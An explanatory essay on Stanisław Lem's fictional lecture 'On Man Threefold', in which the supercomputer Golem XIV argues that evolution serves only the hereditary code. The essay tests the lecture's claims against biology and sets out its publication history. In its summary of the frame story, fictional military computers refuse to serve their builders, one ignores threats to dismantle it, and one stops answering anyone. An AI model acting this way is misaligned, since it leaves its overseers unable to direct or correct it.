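# Golem XIV's lecture "On Man Threefold": evolution as a blind code

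## What is "On Man Threefold", and who is speaking in it?

"On Man Threefold" (*O człowieku trojako*) is a fictional lecture on evolution and the human mind by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the author of *Solaris*. The speaker is Golem XIV, a military supercomputer invented by Lem, who addresses a group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Golem argues that evolution preserves only the hereditary code, a message that each generation copies and passes to the next. In his account, organisms are the means of transmitting the code, and the human mind is a by-product that has begun to escape that role. The text has almost no plot and reads as an essay in Golem's voice. Lem said that many of Golem's views on the "accidental creation of man" were his own, but that Golem expressed them "with more emphasis and pathos".

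### Publication

Around 1970 Lem turned from novels to writing about books that do not exist. *Wielkość urojona*, which the Warsaw house Czytelnik published in 1973, is a collection of introductions to such books. In *Apocryphs*, Lem describes his imitations of reviews, lectures and speeches as boxes that he stacked into stairs until he stood high enough "to make Golem speak". Telltale Books' bibliographic entry, *Golem's Inaugural Lecture*, lists the 1973 volume as the lecture's first appearance. The literary historian Stanisław Bereś (2015) writes in *Potwór z Massachusetts* that the lecture was accompanied in 1973 by a foreword by an invented scientist, an introduction written as if by the publisher MIT Press, and instructions for people about to meet the machine.

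Eight years later, in August 1981, Wydawnictwo Literackie published it as a separate book, *Golem XIV*, with a first printing of about 80,000 copies according to Author Wars' *GOLEM XIV*, a database record. Lem added a second lecture, "Lecture XLIII—About Itself", and an afterword, and left out the publisher's introduction. The two lectures take up only 94 pages, yet Lem told Bereś that no other book had taken him as much effort.

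Both lectures appear in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, translated by Marc E. Heine, where the first is titled "Golem's Inaugural Lecture—About Man Threefold". "On Man Threefold" is another translation of the same Polish title. The date given for the English edition varies between references. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich published it in the United States in 1984, which is also the year given in Author Wars' *Afterword (Golem XIV)*. The often-cited date of 1985 refers to later printings, including the London edition from Secker & Warburg.

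### The machine strategist

The foreword describes how Golem came to lecture at MIT. Lem attributes it to Irving T. Creve, one of the scientists who worked with Golem. In the 1980s the Pentagon adopts the "Sole-Strategist Idea", under which a single machine is to weigh economic, military, political and social data continuously and keep the United States supreme. Congress sets up a board for this, with $19 billion in its first year.

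At first engineers construct each generation of computers, but shortly after 2000 they start breeding them. At night, when demand on the federal computer network is low, the network produces one "synthetic species of Intelligence" after another, sixty-five generations in barely a decade. The offspring are patterns of symbols inside the network, and only the promising ones get a metal casing. Lem had already proposed the method in *Summa technologiae* (1964), his speculative work on the future of technology. He told Bereś that there is no point in building every generation of computers when a large mother computer can hold them as mathematics.

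GOLEM stands for "General Operator, Long-Range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling". The builders put obedience into the machines' structure, but it does not last. In 2023 Golem XII, then chief of the general staff, refuses to work with a general after a routine evaluation of his intelligence. It then insults three members of a Senate commission, and after further clashes the authorities dismantle it. Golem XIII never leaves the factory. At a meeting with military experts, Golem XIV announces its "total disinterest" in Pentagon doctrine and in America's position in the world, and keeps to this position when they threaten to dismantle it. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie, stops answering anyone.

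The total cost is $276 billion, for which the country has obtained what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers" (luminal because they compute with light). A group of congressmen saves Golem XIV and Honest Annie from demolition, and the Pentagon lends both to MIT permanently.

Creve says that curiosity is the only trait Golem shares with its listeners. It is not an enlarged human brain, and it does not want power. It has no personality of its own, though it can adopt any it likes, and no emotions, though it imitates them when that helps people follow. According to the instructions to visitors, between a hundredth and a tenth of the machine usually takes part in a session, while the rest is busy elsewhere. Creve puts its thinking at up to 400,000 times human speed, but the figure in the instructions is more than a million.

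Golem is simplifying for an audience it considers slow, so any gap in the argument could be a flaw in its case or something it left out to help the listeners follow. This gives the lecture an odd kind of authority and lets Lem assert a great deal without having to prove it. Readers who want to know whether the claims are true have to test them as they would anyone else's.

### Parables and three viewpoints

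Golem opens by explaining why it speaks as it does. It says human beings came down from the trees so recently that they cannot think in abstractions for long without something to touch. Even physicists make toy models, as Maxwell did with his little cogwheels when he worked out the theory of electromagnetism. Golem itself began with abstractions and had to make an effort to think in pictures. "I have neither hands for grasping, nor a body, nor lungs," it remarks, and it learned of gases by calculation before it learned of breath. The images in the lecture, such as Robinson Crusoe on his island or a pack of rats in a maze, are therefore concessions to the audience.

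The "threefold" in the title refers to three ways of looking at man. Golem says there are infinitely many possible viewpoints and that these three matter most "for you, not for me".

- The historical and traditional viewpoint is the one from which people have always seen themselves. Here Golem brings in Crusoe: human beings woke up with abilities and limits that they had neither ordered nor desired, and had to manage with them.
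- From the technological viewpoint, Golem judges the human body and brain as an engineer judges a machine. Most of what it has to say about evolution falls under this head, including its promise to "finish what Darwin started".
- The third viewpoint is Golem's own, "entangled in me, like a neo-Archimedean fulcrum". Archimedes wanted a place to stand outside the Earth so that he could move it, and Golem offers a place to stand outside humanity. It declines to sum this viewpoint up and promises to disclose "the thing itself".

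### Heredity, mutation and selection

The technological part assumes some biology. Nearly every living cell contains DNA, a long molecule whose four chemical units work like the letters of an alphabet. A gene is a stretch of that text, usually the instructions for making a protein, and proteins carry out most of the processes that build and run the body. Before a cell divides, it copies the text extremely accurately but not perfectly. Mutations are the copying mistakes that remain, together with damage from radiation and chemicals. Most make no difference or do harm, but a few help.

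Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring each individual has. Aphids, for example, spend much of the year producing daughters that are near-copies of themselves. Suppose one aphid in a thousand has a mutation that makes it slightly harder for birds to spot, so that it leaves eleven surviving daughters for every ten that the others leave. The ratio of mutants to ordinary aphids starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a tenth each generation. After about 73 generations (1.1 to the 73rd power is a little over 1,000), half the population has the mutation, without anyone choosing it or any aphid trying for it.

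Information passes almost entirely from the genes to the body, not the other way. A blacksmith's strong arms do not change the genes that the blacksmith's children inherit. The older view that they might, which biologists associate with Lamarck, was revived in the Soviet Union under the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Lem had studied medicine, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* reports that as a young essayist in Kraków he came into conflict with the official enthusiasm for Lysenko's theories.

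### The gene-centred view, and who had it first

Selection acts on bodies, for example when birds eat some individuals and not others. But bodies die, and in sexual species reproduction breaks up each individual's combination of genes, while a single gene can last for thousands of generations through its copies. On the gene-centred view, selection is therefore most clearly understood as a contest among genes, with organisms as their carriers. Richard Dawkins made this view famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he described living things as "survival machines" for their genes.

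Lem wrote that he had published the concept that Dawkins named "the selfishness of genes" three years before Dawkins did. *The Selfish Gene*, an article on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, goes further and credits him with having "authored" the theory.

The dates support the claim, since the lecture came out in 1973, and the likeness to Dawkins is real. Golem teaches that organisms are "a shield and breastplate for the code", and that "they perish so it can endure". Golem's first law of evolution is "The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission", where the transmitter is the organism and the transmission is the passing on of the code. Lem.pl also quotes a 1972 letter to Michael Kandel, Lem's American translator, in which Lem describes typing the most terrible thoughts possible and putting them into "the iron mouth of a computer", so that he could say what he would not otherwise dare to.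 The passage is good evidence that Lem was working on Golem a year before publication, but it doesn't mention genes.

Although the lecture predates Dawkins, the claim that it was first is weak. Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist, wrote in *Life and Habit* (1878) that a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg, and he presented even this as a common remark. Butler had no theory of genes (he was closer to Lamarck than to Darwin), but he had already fully reversed means and end. Within a few years the German biologist August Weismann gave the reversal a basis in biology by separating the germ line, the chain of reproductive cells that runs unbroken through the generations, from the mortal body that each link in the chain produces. He also cut the tails off successive generations of mice, and their young still grew tails of normal length.

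The modern theory dates from the 1960s. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others can spread. His rule is *rB* > *C*, where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the other animal gains (both counted in offspring), and *r* is the relatedness of the two, roughly the chance that they share the gene through common descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring will spread if a brother or sister gains more than two. Self-sacrifice among relatives is hard to explain if each organism works for its own reproduction, but it can be explained by counting copies of the gene. In 1966 the American biologist George Williams made the general case for this gene-level view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He pointed out that Socrates' body and his particular combination of genes are gone, but some of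 the genes may still be with us.

Jacques Monod, the French molecular biologist whose *Chance and Necessity* appeared in 1970, is the closest of all to Lem in time and tone. Monod defined the essential "project" of living things as the transmission of their hereditary content from one generation to the next, and argued that evolution happens only because the machinery for preserving that content is imperfect. Golem makes both points and adds that perfect copying in the first amoebas would have stopped evolution for good. It also seems to have Monod in mind when it chides theorists who, having combined chance with necessity, conclude that man "could just as easily not exist". In *Sława i Fortuna*, his collected letters to Kandel from 1972 to 1987, Lem (2013) mentions Monod and Darwin, but the index of names doesn't list Butler, Hamilton or Dawkins. Like the lecture, the letters point to Monod,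 though one correspondence can't settle what Lem had read.

Golem claims less than Lem's website does. It credits the primacy of the code to "your molecular biologists" and concedes, "But I have said nothing that is new to you." This is weak evidence, because Golem's listeners live in the 2020s and Lem may have been crediting the biologists of the future. If so, he guessed well, since by 1989 Dawkins could report in a new preface to *The Selfish Gene* that its central message had become "textbook orthodoxy". That message still has critics. In *Selekcjonizm genów Dawkinsa cztery dekady później*, Sieredziński asks whether a gene is discrete enough for selection to act on.

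Golem's account also differs in substance from those of Hamilton, Williams and Dawkins, and this matters more than the dates. Golem observes that organisms come and go in countless numbers, "but there is only one code". The biologists describe many genes, each spreading at the expense of the alternative versions that could occupy its place on the chromosome. This competition explains care among kin, quarrels between parents and offspring, and how some genes get into more than their share of sperm or eggs. Golem sets out its laws without competing genes or calculations of kinship, so it could not have derived any of these results. In 1973 Lem published the picture that Dawkins would later make famous, but without the theory that made it useful to biologists.

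Some of this was Lem's own, including the phrasing of the first law and the treatment of heredity as a language that began with brilliant short sentences and declined into babble. In Polish, the first law (*Sensem przekaźnika jest przekaz*) probably plays on Marshall McLuhan's slogan that the medium is the message. Golem claims novelty only for its third law, "The construction is less perfect than what constructs", by which it means that evolution's engineering got worse as organisms grew larger and more complex. Butler, Weismann, Hamilton, Williams and Monod had no such law, but Lem had been complaining about evolution's workmanship since at least 1964, when he titled a chapter of *Summa technologiae* "A Lampoon of Evolution".

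## Does evolution serve the code, and did its designs get worse?

Golem sums up its case against evolution in three laws. Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* prints all three as Golem's explanation of "the selfishness of the genetic code", but only the first is about that. The second concerns copying errors, and the third workmanship. Someone could accept the first two, as most biologists would in some form, and still reject the third.

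### The relay and the message

The first law is "The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission". Golem compares evolution to a publisher who keeps cancelling the works because he has grown fond of typography. Golem says people still picture an author who publishes ever finer works, with heredity as the printing press. Selection retains whatever gets copied, so an organism that passes nothing on is "like a book without readers" and drops out of the process, however well made it is.

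The English then becomes confusing, because Golem says that a transmission may be a whale, a pine tree or a moth, although a moment earlier the whale was a transmitter. Golem adds that transmissions may make mistakes while transmitters may not. The original Polish, which Borkowski (2023) quotes in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, helps. The transmitter is a *przekaźnik*, or relay, and the transmission is *przekaz*, which can mean either the sending or the message sent. *Sens* means "point" as well as "meaning", so "The point of the relay is the message" would be a fair translation.

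On this reading, a whale is both a message that the code happens to spell out and a relay that has to pass the code on. The message could be anything, so a pine tree would do equally well, but every relay has to transmit the code, and Golem warns that one that rebels disappears without offspring. That is slightly too strong, since a sterile worker bee leaves no offspring but still serves the code through her relatives. With that correction, the law is a good description of what selection keeps. It is harder to tell whether the law also explains what organisms are *for*, because Golem calls the code a letter "written by nobody and sent to nobody".

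### An error that wanders

"Species originate from a mistaken mistake" is also easier to follow in Polish. Borkowski gives it as *gatunki powstają z błądzenia błędu*, and *błądzić* means both to err and to stray. A copying error occurs, later generations copy it faithfully, another error joins it, and the lineage strays. Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, quotes the companion remark that evolution errs doubly, because its bodies are too unreliable to last and its code is unreliable enough to let mistakes in.

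This law also applies to Golem's perfectly copying amoebas. Golem says that evolution would have stopped with them and that they would have had the planet to themselves until the sun went cold. The first claim is right, since selection needs differences to work on. In the second, Golem assumes that the world stays the same. Around 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of what then lived. A population of perfect copies could not have adapted to that or any other change, so it seems more likely to have died out than to have lasted as long as the sun.

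Golem says copying errors occur because thermodynamics makes infallible copying impossible, and it rejects the idea that evolution left a margin of error on purpose to feed its own inventiveness. The random jostling of molecules does rule out perfect copying, but it doesn't explain the error rate that organisms actually have. In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a cell can copy more accurately by using energy to check a step more than once. The enzyme that copies DNA gets roughly one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair bring this down to about one in a billion or better. The proofreading and repair machinery evolved, and it can also decay. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, several lost part of their repair system, and their mutation rates rose about a hundredfold.

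The American geneticist Michael Lynch has proposed that the mutation rate settles at what he calls the drift barrier. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying. But each further improvement brings a smaller benefit, and chance also affects which individuals leave offspring. In a population with *N* effective breeders, selection has little effect on an advantage smaller than about 1/(2*N*), so improvement stops there, well short of any physical limit. Sung, Ackerman, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Drift-Barrier Hypothesis and Mutation-Rate Evolution*, found that larger populations have lower mutation rates across bacteria and more complex organisms, as the hypothesis predicts. The pond microbe *Paramecium* makes only about a tenth as many errors per letter and division as *E. coli*, so the bacterium's rate is not the lowest possible. Lynch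 and Golem agree that nobody set the rate to encourage novelty, but they disagree about what did set it, and the evidence supports Lynch.

### Feeding on a star

Golem restates the third law, "The construction is less perfect than what constructs", as a "negative gradient" in evolution's designs, but the two claims differ. The law compares every organism's code with the body it builds, while the gradient compares evolution's early, small works with its later, large ones.

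Golem cites the embryo as evidence for the law. Development begins with molecular precision and gets "more stupid the closer it is to the finish", as if brilliant engineers with fast computers put up buildings that tilted once the scaffolding came down. Golem illustrates the gradient by comparing the alga with the eagle. The alga turns sunlight directly into its own body, so "it feeds on a star", yet people rank it below the eagle because it is simpler. The eagle feeds on mice, which feed on the roots of plants, and everything above the plants lives by eating something else. Golem says the eagle would be a "photoflyer" if evolution had worked for the good of life rather than the code. Instead, it says, evolution slid from atomic physics to medieval engineering, with levers for joints, bellows for lungs and a pump for a heart.

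The first step of photosynthesis deserves the praise. Colin Wraight and Roderick Clayton reported in 1974 that in a purple bacterium practically every photon that reaches the reaction centre moves an electron. Energy is lost before and after that step. Zhu, Long and Ort went through the process step by step in *What Is the Maximum Efficiency with Which Photosynthesis Can Convert Solar Energy into Biomass?* (2008). They found that most plants can convert at most 4.6% of the energy in sunlight, and plants such as maize that concentrate carbon dioxide in their leaves at most 6%. Crops in the field usually convert about 1%.

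Golem asks its listeners how on earth they are going to master photosynthesis, but the process is inefficient, partly because of rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. Rubisco handles only a few molecules a second, and in most plants it picks up oxygen instead about one time in four or five. The plant then has to use energy to repair the result. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter repair route, and the plants put on about 40% more mass in field trials.

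In rubisco's defense, Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued in 2006 that the enzyme faces a trade-off between speed and telling carbon dioxide from oxygen, and that most versions of it are close to the best compromise available. If so, rubisco is a well-tuned solution to a problem that evolution created by adopting the enzyme when the air held almost no oxygen. Golem complains of the same thing in hearts and lungs.

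Could the photoflyer work? *Energetics of Free-Ranging Mammals, Reptiles, and Birds* (Nagy, Girard and Brown, 1999) found that a wild bird weighing *M* grams uses about 10.5 × *M*^0.681 kilojoules a day. For a 4.5-kilogram eagle, that is 3,200 kilojoules, or 37 watts on average. Sunlight at the Earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre over day, night and all latitudes, according to a 2013 energy budget by Martin Wild and colleagues. An eagle with 0.65 square metres of wing, roughly right for a golden eagle, would receive 120 watts if it held both wings flat to the sky around the clock.

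At the 1% efficiency typical of crops, photosynthesis would supply 1.2 watts, about 3% of what the eagle needs. At 4.6%, the ceiling for most plants, it would supply 5.5 watts, or 15%. The eagle would need an efficiency of 31% to break even, nearly seven times that ceiling. In a Scottish December, when average sunlight falls below 20 watts per square metre, it would starve even at 100%.

So the alga's method could not power an eagle, and eating mice is a good solution. The eagle gets energy from light that fell on square kilometres of hillside, even though most of that energy is lost at each step of the food chain. Golem can answer that a better evolution would have improved on photosynthesis, and 31% efficiency breaks no law of physics (the best laboratory solar cells exceed it). But if photosynthesis needed improving, it was not the perfection from which everything declined.

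Size explains much of the rest. When an animal doubles in length, its surface grows fourfold and its weight eightfold, so it catches half as much light per gram. Size also explains the need for pumps. The time a molecule takes to drift a distance *x* through water is about *x*²/(2*D*), where *D* for oxygen is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Oxygen would cross a cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide in a fortieth of a second, but would take a month to drift ten centimetres. An animal the size of an eagle therefore needs something like what Golem calls "the miserable hydraulics of the circulation of the blood", unless force fields or some other technology can do the job, and Golem never explains how they would.

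### Did life begin at its best?

Golem's argument also requires sunlight to have come first as a source of energy. In its account, there were just enough ready-made organic compounds to start life, which then had to capture sunlight or perish because "there was no one else at the time to feed on". There was certainly no prey, but the chemistry of the young planet was another source of energy.

Moody, Álvarez-Carretero, Mahendrarajah and colleagues (2024), in *The Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor and Its Impact on the Early Earth System*, reconstructed the population from which all living things descend. Comparing genomes can reach about as far back as this population, though life began earlier. They date it to about 4.2 billion years ago and infer that it had some 2,600 proteins and a metabolism that probably ran on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, without light. Photosynthesis evolved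 later, in one group of bacteria. Algae got it later still, when an ancestor swallowed one of those bacteria and kept it. This order is a difficulty for Golem's argument, because if photosynthesis is the high point, evolution's designs improved for a long time before reaching it, and the alga is a late design assembled from two organisms.

Golem compares the origin of the code to rats in a maze. If there are enough rats, one will get out. It supports this with the ergodic hypothesis, an idea from physics that a system left running long enough passes through all its possible states. Evolution can't be ergodic in that sense. A protein of 100 units, each one of 20 kinds, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. Life has tried almost none of the possibilities, so the argument works only if the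 maze has a great many exits, meaning that a great many of the possibilities would succeed. That may be true of codes. Golem uses the same argument to conclude that intelligence is nearly certain to arise, but nobody knows how many of the possibilities lead to intelligence.

### When selection stopped checking

The best part of the case is Golem's explanation for the decline. The earliest organisms were so small that their internal organs were single large molecules, and an organism failed if one of these came out slightly wrong. Golem attributes the resulting precision to "inflexibility of the criteria" rather than to inventiveness. As bodies grew, so did the distance between assembling an organism and testing it. Organisms no longer had to be correct down to the atom. Any that transmitted the code passed selection, and their bodies incorporated "whatever techniques happened to turn up".

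This claim is too sweeping as stated. Selection still acts on single molecules in large animals: one changed letter in the gene for haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease when inherited from both parents. Large organs made of crude parts can also come close to physical limits. At the faintest sound a person can hear, the eardrum moves by less than the width of an atom and passes this motion through three small bones that work as levers, a technology Golem derides.

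Yet Golem was right that selection gets laxer as bodies get bigger, and Lynch's work helps explain why. Large animals live in much smaller populations than microbes. By the 1/(2*N) rule, a population with 10,000 effective breeders, a common estimate for humans over much of their past, can't reliably weed out a defect that lowers fitness by less than one part in 20,000. In a population of 100 million, selection can act on effects thousands of times smaller. *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (Lynch and Conery, 2003) argues that much of the clutter in the genomes of larger organisms built up for this reason. Golem attributed the laxity to Nature's indifference to how the code gets passed on, but much of it comes from chance in small populations.

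The clutter in the genome also fits Golem's general picture, but not its figures. Golem says that the chromosomes of a reptile or mammal are a thousand times longer than those of an amoeba or an alga, and that the extra length went into building embryos. The ratio is about right for bacteria, since humans have some 3.1 billion letters of DNA and *E. coli* has 4.6 million, but it is badly wrong for amoebas. A 1968 measurement gave *Amoeba dubia* about 670 billion letters, over 200 times the human total. The method was crude and the figure may be far too high, but some single-celled organisms do have larger genomes than people. Most of the extra human DNA did not go into building embryos either. Less than 2% of the human genome specifies proteins, and nearly half consists of sequences that copied themselves around the genome, or their remains. Golem calls the long chromosomal sentences "jabbering",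 which describes them better than its claim about embryos does.

Biologists now also have a mechanism by which complexity can grow without improving anything, which *Irremediable Complexity?* (Gray, Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues, 2010) calls constructive neutral evolution. Suppose protein A does a job alone, and protein B happens to stick to it, with no effect. A mutation then damages A in a way that would normally be fatal, but B compensates, so the mutation survives and the job now takes both proteins. Many further mutations can deepen this dependence but few can undo it, so the machinery tends to become more complex.

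In 2012, Gregory Finnigan and colleagues tested a case by rebuilding ancient proteins from a ring inside a cellular pump. In fungi the ring needs three kinds of protein, while the ancestral ring needed only two. A gene had duplicated, and each copy's protein then lost the ability to fill some of the positions the original could fill, so the fungi gained a part without gaining a new function.

Golem describes something very close to this when it says that the longer the thread of code, "the more irreversible the things in it". But constructive neutral evolution supports only half of Golem's argument. The fungal ring is more complex than the old one, but it works about as well. The process also occurs among single molecules, exactly where Golem says strict selection kept everything brilliant.

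### Whose standard?

Golem's first and third laws seem to conflict, whatever the biology turns out to be. By the first law, passing on the code is the only thing that counts in evolution. Eagles and algae both pass it on, so by that standard an eagle is as good as an alga. To call the eagle worse, as the third law does, Golem needs a second standard, and the first law seems to rule one out.

Golem anticipates this problem. It says that external standards depend on how much the judge knows, and that it would be irrational to make rational demands of something "begun by nonreason". It will therefore judge evolution only by evolution's own standards, meaning "by the culmination of its inventions". Photosynthesis shows what the code can do, and the eagle falls short by that standard.

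This reply doesn't work, because someone still has to choose what counts as the culmination. Golem picks the capture of energy. An admirer of eagles might pick flight or eyesight, and then the alga would come last. Even for energy, the ranking depends on what one measures. Golem puts muscle below algae, yet muscle turns roughly a quarter of the chemical energy it uses into work, while photosynthesis stores under a twentieth of the energy in sunlight. The two do different jobs, so these figures don't show that either is the better machine, and nothing in evolution ranks one above the other.

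Late in the lecture Golem concedes much of this. It says technical measurement applies only to what can be stated as a task. If celestial engineers had set up the code to be copied reliably for ever, they would deserve a very low mark for a planet that stopped copying and took up philosophy, since anyone who makes a rocket while meaning to make a shovel "is a bungler". But there were no engineers, so Golem concludes that the measurement shows merely that the "initial criterion" deteriorated. Even this conclusion is too strong, because the criterion of passing on the code has been the same since the first cell, and only the range of bodies that could meet it has changed.

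Owczarek reads the gradient as a denial that biological evolution makes progress, in contrast with technology, where machines do get better. This weaker claim holds up. If selection keeps whatever suffices, we should expect makeshift designs, and complexity is no sign of quality. This follows from the first law alone and doesn't require that designs have worsened since the algae.

Lem had avoided this mistake in *Summa Technologiae*, nine years before the lecture. According to Joanna Zylinska, the book's English translator, Lem describes evolution's designs in the closing chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution", as opportunistic, shortsighted, miserly, extravagant, chaotic and illogical. The chapter has sections called "In the Eyes of the Designer" and "Reconstructing Man", and Lem later explained that the book's key idea was that engineers would find a gold mine of inspiration for future constructions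 in biology. An engineer who wants to rebuild the human body has purposes, and can fairly say that evolution's work serves them badly. Golem makes the same complaint but attributes the standard to evolution, which has no purposes.

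## How does the lecture explain the human mind, and what future does it give it?

Golem says the brain arose because the code could no longer keep the body's parts working together. The code could still start bodies off, but as they grew larger and shoddier (the negative gradient again), they needed something inside them to watch over the tissues, and this was the brain's first job. Intelligence, Golem says, "originated in oppression, for the sake of servitude". It compares evolution to a colonial exploiter whose subjects have fallen into anarchy, and calls the brain a deputy, a spy and a governor.

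### The code's deputy

The brain is the code's deputy, but it never learns its purpose because the code is a set of molecules and can't communicate that purpose. A hungry animal looks for food and a frightened one runs away without needing to know that this helps pass on its genes. Golem calls the relationship feudal because the brain runs the body but has no power over the code. It considers this fortunate, since if evolution had worked as Lamarck thought and let brains redesign bodies, the dinosaurs' changes would have been disastrous. Brains that served their bodies also served the code, so they grew by positive feedback.

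Biologists would accept much of this, but size and disorder can't be the whole reason for having a brain. A giant sequoia is far bigger than any animal and has no nerves. A sea squirt larva swims with a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock for life and breaks most of the brain down. Animals seem to need brains mainly to move around. Golem also leaves out that the brain's energy use limits the feedback. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so a bigger brain has to bring enough benefit to justify the extra energy, and most lineages have survived with small ones.

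The growing brain eventually produced language, which Golem calls "a duplicate shadow of the code". Both make endless different messages from a few units, four chemical letters in DNA and a few dozen sounds in speech. Golem considers this repetition an inexhaustible enigma and puts off discussing it. Language also lets people pass on what they have learned, which genes can't do. Luck helped as well. Our tree-dwelling, plant-eating ancestors ended up among steppes, glaciers and rainforests, where they turned to meat and then to hunting, and only resourcefulness kept them alive.

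### The gap that culture fills

Golem tells the same story from the human side in the opening part of the lecture. It says intelligence replaced something humans had lost, though people usually think of it as an addition to what other animals have. To be intelligent is to do "on one's own" what animals "have assigned to them beforehand" by heredity. Early humans had lost their inherited instructions but weren't yet intelligent enough to work out new ones, so in Golem's words, "there was more freedom than Intelligence".

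Humans filled the gap with culture (rules, goals and values), which they attributed to spirits and gods. This mistake was useful because people obey a god more readily than another person. According to Golem, culture works fully only until people recognise that they invented it. Once anthropologists had compared the world's cultures, people could see that each might have been different. The rules lost their authority and the gap reopened, which Golem says cannot be reversed.

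The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen had made a similar case in *Der Mensch* (1940), which described humans as deficient beings, short of instincts and dependent on institutions. But William James argued in 1890 that humans have more instincts than other animals, and that we behave flexibly because our impulses conflict. Babies suck without being taught, so Golem exaggerates the loss of instinct.

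Humans do depend on culture, though. Bitter manioc, a staple root in parts of the Amazon, releases cyanide. Tukanoan people in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and the immediate symptoms. A clever person who experimented would probably drop the remaining steps and slowly poison the family. In this case, following the tradition protects people better than their own reasoning would, much as Golem says.

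But the manioc example also counts against Golem's claim that culture collapses once people understand it, because anyone who learns about the cyanide has a better reason to keep following the procedure. Drivers know that officials wrote the traffic rules, and most still stop at red lights. Golem's claim fits best where a rule gets its authority from a belief about its origin, as a divine commandment does. *Modele ewolucji u Lema* (Jarzębski, 2006), a study of how Lem's fiction treats evolution, attributes to Lem himself the milder view that a culture's axioms aren't rational but no society can exist without them. On that view, people could know they made the rules and still need them.

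### Was intelligence bound to arise?

Golem says that man was "utterly unforeseeable and also in the highest degree probable". Our species might never have existed, but some species would reach intelligence "with a probability approaching unity the longer the process went on". Wojewoda (2025) includes only the first point in *Projekt Golem XXV*, an essay on what people expect from intelligent machines, where he summarises the lecture as saying that we might just as well not exist.

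Golem explains the distinction using Shakespeare. Nobody could have predicted his poems a thousand years earlier, and he might have died in childhood, but the English language made some kind of poetry possible. Golem thinks the language of the code made intelligence possible in the same sense. The comparison shows how something can be likely in general but unpredictable in detail, though it doesn't show that intelligence was likely. We can be confident that a language will produce poetry because thousands of languages have done so, whereas we know of only one planet with life.

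Golem again relies on the ergodic hypothesis for the probability itself, although life has tried almost none of the possible proteins. A system can also pass through all its possible states only if it never gets stuck, and extinction is permanent. Golem also names two histories without intelligence: one in which evolution kept improving until it reached the photoflyer, and one in which the code never held its bodies together with a nervous system. If either could have happened, intelligence was not inevitable.

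The other problem is that there may not be enough time. Golem says that if intelligence had not appeared in this billion years, it would have appeared in the next. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, so there may be only one billion years left. Suppose intelligence arises at random, after an average wait of τ years. The chance that it has appeared by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), which eventually approaches certainty. But if τ is 100 billion years and a planet like the Earth offers 6 billion, the chance is about 6%.

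The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we rewound the tape of life and played it again, we would be most unlikely to get anything like human intelligence. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he discussed the Burgess Shale in Canada, which preserves sea animals from about 508 million years ago, many of them unlike anything alive. He could see nothing in the surviving lineages that would have let an observer predict their survival. Palaeontologists have since fitted many of the strange animals into known groups, which weakens his example but doesn't settle the argument.

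Lenski's team can replay evolution on a small scale, because it keeps frozen samples of its bacteria and can restart them. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Zachary Blount and colleagues reran that population from different points in its past, and only samples from about generation 20,000 onwards evolved the ability again. Some earlier change had made it possible, as Gould would expect. But in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that favoured citrate-eaters more strongly, and got them within 12 to 100 generations. How hard the step is therefore depends greatly on the surroundings.

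In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from dates alone that intelligent life is probably rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will last about 10 billion. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of stars. If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should have appeared far earlier, and it would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about that long. So it probably takes much longer, and on most planets the star dies first. Observers appear only on the exceptions, usually late in the star's life.

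Carter attributed this to a few "hard steps", each unlikely in the time available. If life has to complete *n* of them in order, the chance of finishing by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. Among the planets that finish within a period *T*, the average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1). With one hard step, that average is halfway through the period, which matches Carter's dates. With the shorter future that Mills and colleagues cite, humans arrived 70–80% of the way through, which fits three or four steps better. Carter's first two candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the brain's development. Golem explains the first with its rats and the second with the same ergodic argument. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), uses the name "A-plus" for the view that intelligent life will occur wherever it can, which is close to Golem's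 position.

Mills and colleagues question Carter's assumption that outside conditions did not delay evolution. At the altitude of the highest permanent settlements, people get 53–59% as much oxygen as at sea level today. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. A lack of breathable air would therefore have delayed even an easy step.

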